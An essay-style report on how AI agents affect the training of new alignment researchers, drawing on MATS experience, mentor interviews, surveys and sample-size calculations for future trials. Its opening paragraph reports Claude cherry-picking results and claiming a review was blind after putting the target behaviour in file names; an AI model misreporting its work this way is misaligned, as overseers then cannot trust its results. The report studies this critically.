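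Claude was also bad at scientific reasoning in ways a beginner might easily miss. It cherry-picked results and dismissed negative ones as noise. The fellow often asked for a blind review, in which other copies of the model had to work out what behaviour a dataset showed. Claude frequently put the name of the behaviour in the file name and then reported that the review had been blind. The fellow seems to have learned something about checking work from these mistakes. This is a small counterexample to the worry that agents remove the errors people learn from, though it depended on the fellow noticing the mistakes.

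Much of what the fellow learned about judgment seems to have come from the mentors. The fellow's team explored for about five of the twelve weeks before settling on a project, which is unusually long for MATS. Each Thursday the fellows presented their experiments for just under an hour, and sometimes found that a full day's work had been doomed from the start. The fellow called this soul-crushing but very educational. Other fellows also helped, and from dinner conversation the fellow learned that other people were already pursuing two of the team's good ideas.

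Some of the speed came from how the fellow spent money on computing. Instead of running two graphics processors overnight for eight hours, the fellow learned to run 32 of them for half an hour, at about the same cost. This matters because waiting for runs limited how much AI could speed up a project in the 26-week example. MATS gave each fellow $1,000 a week for computing in cohort 9, and *MATS Autumn 2026 Fellowship* lists $8,000 a month, so if next year's fellows finish projects faster, the reason may be the larger budget rather than better agents.

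### Mentors who trust the work less

Mentors in open-source software have faced similar problems on a larger scale. Google Summer of Code pays newcomers to work on open-source projects under a mentor, and some of them later become mentors. For *Mentorship, Interrupted*, Xing, Feng and colleagues (2026) analysed 15 discussions about AI on the programme's private mailing list and interviewed 15 mentors and organisers in June and July 2026.

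The mentors said they now learned much less about a newcomer from that person's work. One chose an applicant whose proposal looked correct, then found that the applicant couldn't use Git, the standard tool for tracking changes to code. Another asked contributors why they had made a change and got an AI-written answer. An organisation that had used tasks of varying difficulty to tell applicants apart now has to meet more of them in person.

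Mentors therefore spend much of their former teaching time checking work. One mentor estimated that reviews took 20% to 30% longer when the contributor had disclosed using AI, because the work needed extra tests. One organisation left the programme because it could no longer cope. Mentors are already scarce in alignment, so if each fellow's work needs more checking, AI could slow down training even while it speeds up each fellow's projects.

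Some mentors check contributors' work and teach them at the same time by asking why they chose an approach and how they tested it. If a contributor can't answer, these mentors treat that as the problem, whoever wrote the code. Mentors who instead banned AI had to prove that it had written a contribution, which they found nearly impossible.

The mentors also saw benefits: one thought AI helped newcomers ask more nuanced questions, and another could hardly have found time to mentor without AI summaries. Xing and colleagues didn't interview any newcomers, so the study covers only the learning that mentors can see, and the mentors said they see less of it than they used to. A restricted mailing list may also attract people with complaints.

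At least one researcher reports using AI for a task they sometimes gave to students. The researcher, quoted in Willison (2026), used to test a new idea by putting something together clumsily or asking a student to run something short. Now they ask Claude Code and get a first answer without taking up anyone else's time. This is one person's account, so it can't show how common the change is in research. Beane saw surgical residents lose practice in much the same way when senior surgeons stopped needing their help.

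### Students and researchers in other sciences

Larger surveys exist in other sciences. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a February and March survey of 1,260 quantitative social scientists, about 30% of them doctoral students. Of these, 81% had used AI in their research, but only 20% used a coding agent more than once a week. The share using agents that often was 39% among economists and 6% among public health researchers. Researchers with typically male names used agents at more than twice the rate of those with typically female names.

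Just over a quarter of doctoral students and postdocs regularly used an AI agent, more than double the rate among tenured professors. The researchers with the most left to learn are therefore the most likely to have an agent doing some of their work.

Anthropic compared what users and non-users had produced over the previous six months, adjusting for field, career stage and the week they answered. On average, users had started about 10% more projects (a quarter of a project) and posted about 75% more working papers (half a paper), but they hadn't submitted more papers to journals.

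This pattern could arise if agents help people produce drafts but not judge or finish them, or if the extra papers weren't ready yet, since few people had used agents for long. Early users may also have been more productive to begin with. Anthropic, which sells the agent most of them used, recruited people by offering access to it and counted projects without judging their quality.

The survey is the first stage of a randomized experiment that gives researchers access to Claude Code. The experiment should show whether agents cause the extra output, and Anthropic plans to examine the content of the work as well as the amount. This would greatly improve the evidence. But unless Anthropic also tests how participants perform without the agent, the experiment won't show what the doctoral students among them learned.

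Many PhD students say they would rather not hand over to AI the parts of research that involve the most judgment. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (Angelini and Lyrvall, 2026) analyses a survey that the journal *Nature* ran in May and June 2025. The 3,785 respondents, who were studying science, engineering, mathematics or medicine in 107 countries, said how comfortable they were using AI for five research tasks.

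| Group | Share of students | Attitude |
|---|---|---|
| Division of labour | 44% | Comfortable using AI to track and summarise papers, much less so for writing, data analysis or designing experiments |
| Status quo | 34% | Uncomfortable with all five, most of all with writing, analysis and design |
| All-purpose | 16% | Broadly comfortable with all five |
| Undecided | 7% | Mostly answered "don't know" |

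If students act on these preferences, most still design their own experiments and interpret their own data, so they keep practising the skills that are slow to learn.

But students who feel uneasy about delegating a task may well do it anyway when a deadline approaches. By early 2026, 97% of the social scientists who used agents, and 77% of those who used only other AI tools, used AI to write code for data analysis. They were different people in different fields from the students asked about comfort, and writing the code for an analysis isn't the same as deciding what it means. Angelini and Lyrvall found no detectable difference between students in the first two years of a PhD and those further along. The respondents had also chosen to take part.

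These sources record what people produced, how mentors rated them, what they thought they had gained, or what they felt comfortable delegating, but none measures time to independence. Other fields have no better data. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviewed the wider evidence on general-purpose AI assistants and found nothing, at any meaningful scale, that links how individuals use them to what those individuals can later do alone.

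### What a better study would measure

A study of how long newcomers take to become independent would have to follow them for years and record when each first led a project that outside experts judged sound. The experts would also need to know who made each decision in the project.

Suppose training takes four years on average, with a standard deviation of 1.5 years. If AI shortened the average to three years, the effect size d would be 1/1.5, or 0.67. A study could detect an effect this large with about 36 people per group, but it would have to wait until nearly everyone had become independent. Someone who started in January 2027 might not finish until 2031 or later, and by then nobody would be using the AI systems whose effect the study measured.

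Researchers could measure outcomes sooner, for example by checking after two years who has led a sound project. If 20% of one group and 35% of the other had done so, detecting that difference would take about 138 people per group, because knowing whether someone has led a project is less informative than knowing the date they first did. Some people will also take jobs where they never get to choose a research question, and the study would have to avoid counting them as unable to choose one.

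Shorter tests could provide earlier evidence about the separate skills. Fellows could explain one of their own experiments without AI, or look for an error planted in an agent's code. An ordinary coding test would be less useful. MATS's *Does the CodeSignal paradox replicate across cohorts?* (2026) reports that applicants' scores on a standard coding test predicted who got in, but not how mentors rated them afterwards. The correlations between scores and ratings in three cohorts were −0.11, −0.18 and 0.02. This may be partly because most people with low scores never became fellows, but coding scores evidently don't distinguish well among those who did.

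The tests should also come some time after the training. Fan cites a trial in which people who had studied with unrestricted access to a chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. A test on the last day of a fellowship could miss an effect like that.

To measure judgment, experts could rate several project proposals that each fellow wrote under supervision, without knowing which group the fellow was in. *AI & Expertise research with patent lawyers*, a registered trial, also uses blind raters and repeats its tasks after three months.

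MATS's taste test could be another measure. According to MATS's *Work test score distributions & sub-score relationships* (2026), scores on the test's two parts correlate at 0.64, so they seem to capture something fairly consistent. They are almost unrelated to MATS's score for applicants' backgrounds. However, the test doesn't strongly predict which applicants make it onto a mentor's list. Applicants who did had a higher taste score than those who didn't in about 63% of pairings. Fellows would need a new scenario when they retook the test, and someone would have to watch them take it.

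Expert ratings are also unreliable, because even experienced safety researchers often disagree about proposals. If only 30% of the variation in one expert's ratings reflected real differences in quality, a study that would need 64 people per group with a perfect measure would need 213. Averaging four experts' ratings would reduce this to about 101, but the field is short of experts' time.

The study should report the spread of results as well as the average. Yao notes that when the junior patent lawyers later worked without AI, they showed no average gain, but more of them scored either well or poorly than in the comparison group. AI may have sped up learning for some and replaced it for others. Among alignment fellows, an average effect of zero could similarly include some who became independent sooner and some who never did.

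### How many fellows it would take

A common target for a trial is 80% power, which means that if the effect is real, the trial has an 80% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. The number of people needed in each group is then roughly

n = 16 / d²

Detecting an effect of half a standard deviation (d = 0.5) would take 64 people in each group. That is a fairly large effect, though smaller than the loss on the quiz in Shen and Tamkin's trial. MATS takes about 120 fellows per cohort, according to its overview of selection data, so the trial would need slightly more than a whole cohort, and every mentor would have to agree to take part.

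The trial would need even more people if some of the control group used AI anyway. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot, 35% of the people who weren't supposed to use AI did. In the second, about 25% still did, despite stricter warnings. If a quarter of the control group gets the full effect of AI, the difference between the groups shrinks from 0.5 to 0.375.

| Situation | Difference between groups (d) | People per group | MATS cohorts needed |
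|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone follows the rules | 0.5 | 64 | 1.1 |
| A quarter of the control group uses AI | 0.375 | 114 | 1.9 |
| 35% of the control group uses AI | 0.325 | 152 | 2.5 |
| The true effect is 0.3 and everyone follows the rules | 0.3 | 178 | 3.0 |
| The true effect is 0.2 and everyone follows the rules | 0.2 | 400 | 6.7 |

Adjusting for participants' starting ability would reduce the sample needed from 64 per group to about 48 at best, since MATS (2026) estimates that information from applications explains at most about a quarter of the variation in mentors' ratings. MATS now runs three cohorts a year, so a study could also pool cohorts, as long as it assigned people at random within each one. Otherwise the study could not separate the effect of the training method from the effect of newer models.

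Shen and Tamkin solved their problem by switching recruitment platforms and recording participants' screens. Screen recording works for an hour-long session, but few fellows would accept it for three months.

In August 2025 METR began an experiment on how much AI speeds up experienced open-source developers, who submitted tasks and then learned whether they could use AI for each one. METR (2026) reported in February that the results were unreliable, largely because more developers were refusing to take part if they had to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One developer didn't finish any of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably made the problem worse.

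The missing tasks were the ones where developers expected AI to help most, so the data probably understated the speedup. A study of fellows would have a similar bias if those who relied most on agents refused to join. Fellows also have more to lose than METR's developers, because they have a few months to produce work that may decide their next job. A mentor who wants to see how people work with their usual tools has little reason to take on someone who can't use them.

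METR's method would also be poorly suited to measuring learning. Switching AI on and off from task to task can show how long each task takes, but what a fellow learns on one task carries over to the next. A study of learning has to assign each person to work with or without AI for a while, which METR notes makes it harder to detect an effect.

### Comparing ways of using AI

The most practical solution is probably to let everyone use AI and randomize how they use it. One group of fellows could use agents as they liked. The other could use the same agents, but would have to predict each result before seeing it and explain the code before running the next experiment. Fan proposes varying whether the AI supplies answers, hints, feedback or an evaluation of the learner's own attempt. Fan also recommends recording what people do, because one person may passively use a system that gives hints,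 while another may check every answer from a system that gives them freely.

*AI Cosmos* (2026) reports a trial in which every group used AI. People who learned with a specially designed system gained more than those with a plain assistant (d = 0.56, 95% confidence interval 0.10 to 1.05). Their advantage over people whose AI was set up to act as a teacher was smaller (d = 0.34) and could easily have been due to chance. With about 30 to 44 people per group, the trial was too small to distinguish a slight improvement from a very large one.

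The difference between two good ways of using AI may be smaller than the difference between using it and not using it. In earlier trials that encouraged better habits, several of the effects were around 0.2 standard deviations. Detecting a difference that small would take 400 people per group, or more than two years of MATS cohorts.

Fellows might also accept a short restriction that applies to everyone at some point. Half could code without AI for the first two weeks and the other half for two weeks near the end, and everyone could take a test without AI in between. The law-school trial that Midwest Frontier AI describes was a similar compromise, since it restricted one group's use of AI instead of banning it. Two weeks may be too short to affect research judgment, but it would be long enough to test whether early debugging practice helps people catch an agent's errors later.

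A gentler option is to change the price of help, as Wu and colleagues did in their puzzle study. A fellowship could give some fellows more agent credit than others. But if only 30% of the fellows who got extra credit worked differently because of it, an effect of 0.5 would shrink to 0.15, and the study would need about 711 people per group.

These designs can show which way of using AI produces independent researchers sooner, but not whether AI shortens training, because that would require a comparison group that never uses it. The first question is arguably more useful now that few newcomers would agree to train without AI. MATS already rates its fellows, tests applicants' taste and surveys its alumni. To run one of these designs, it would mainly need to add random assignment and a supervised test, and to keep asking former fellows who chose the question behind their latest project.
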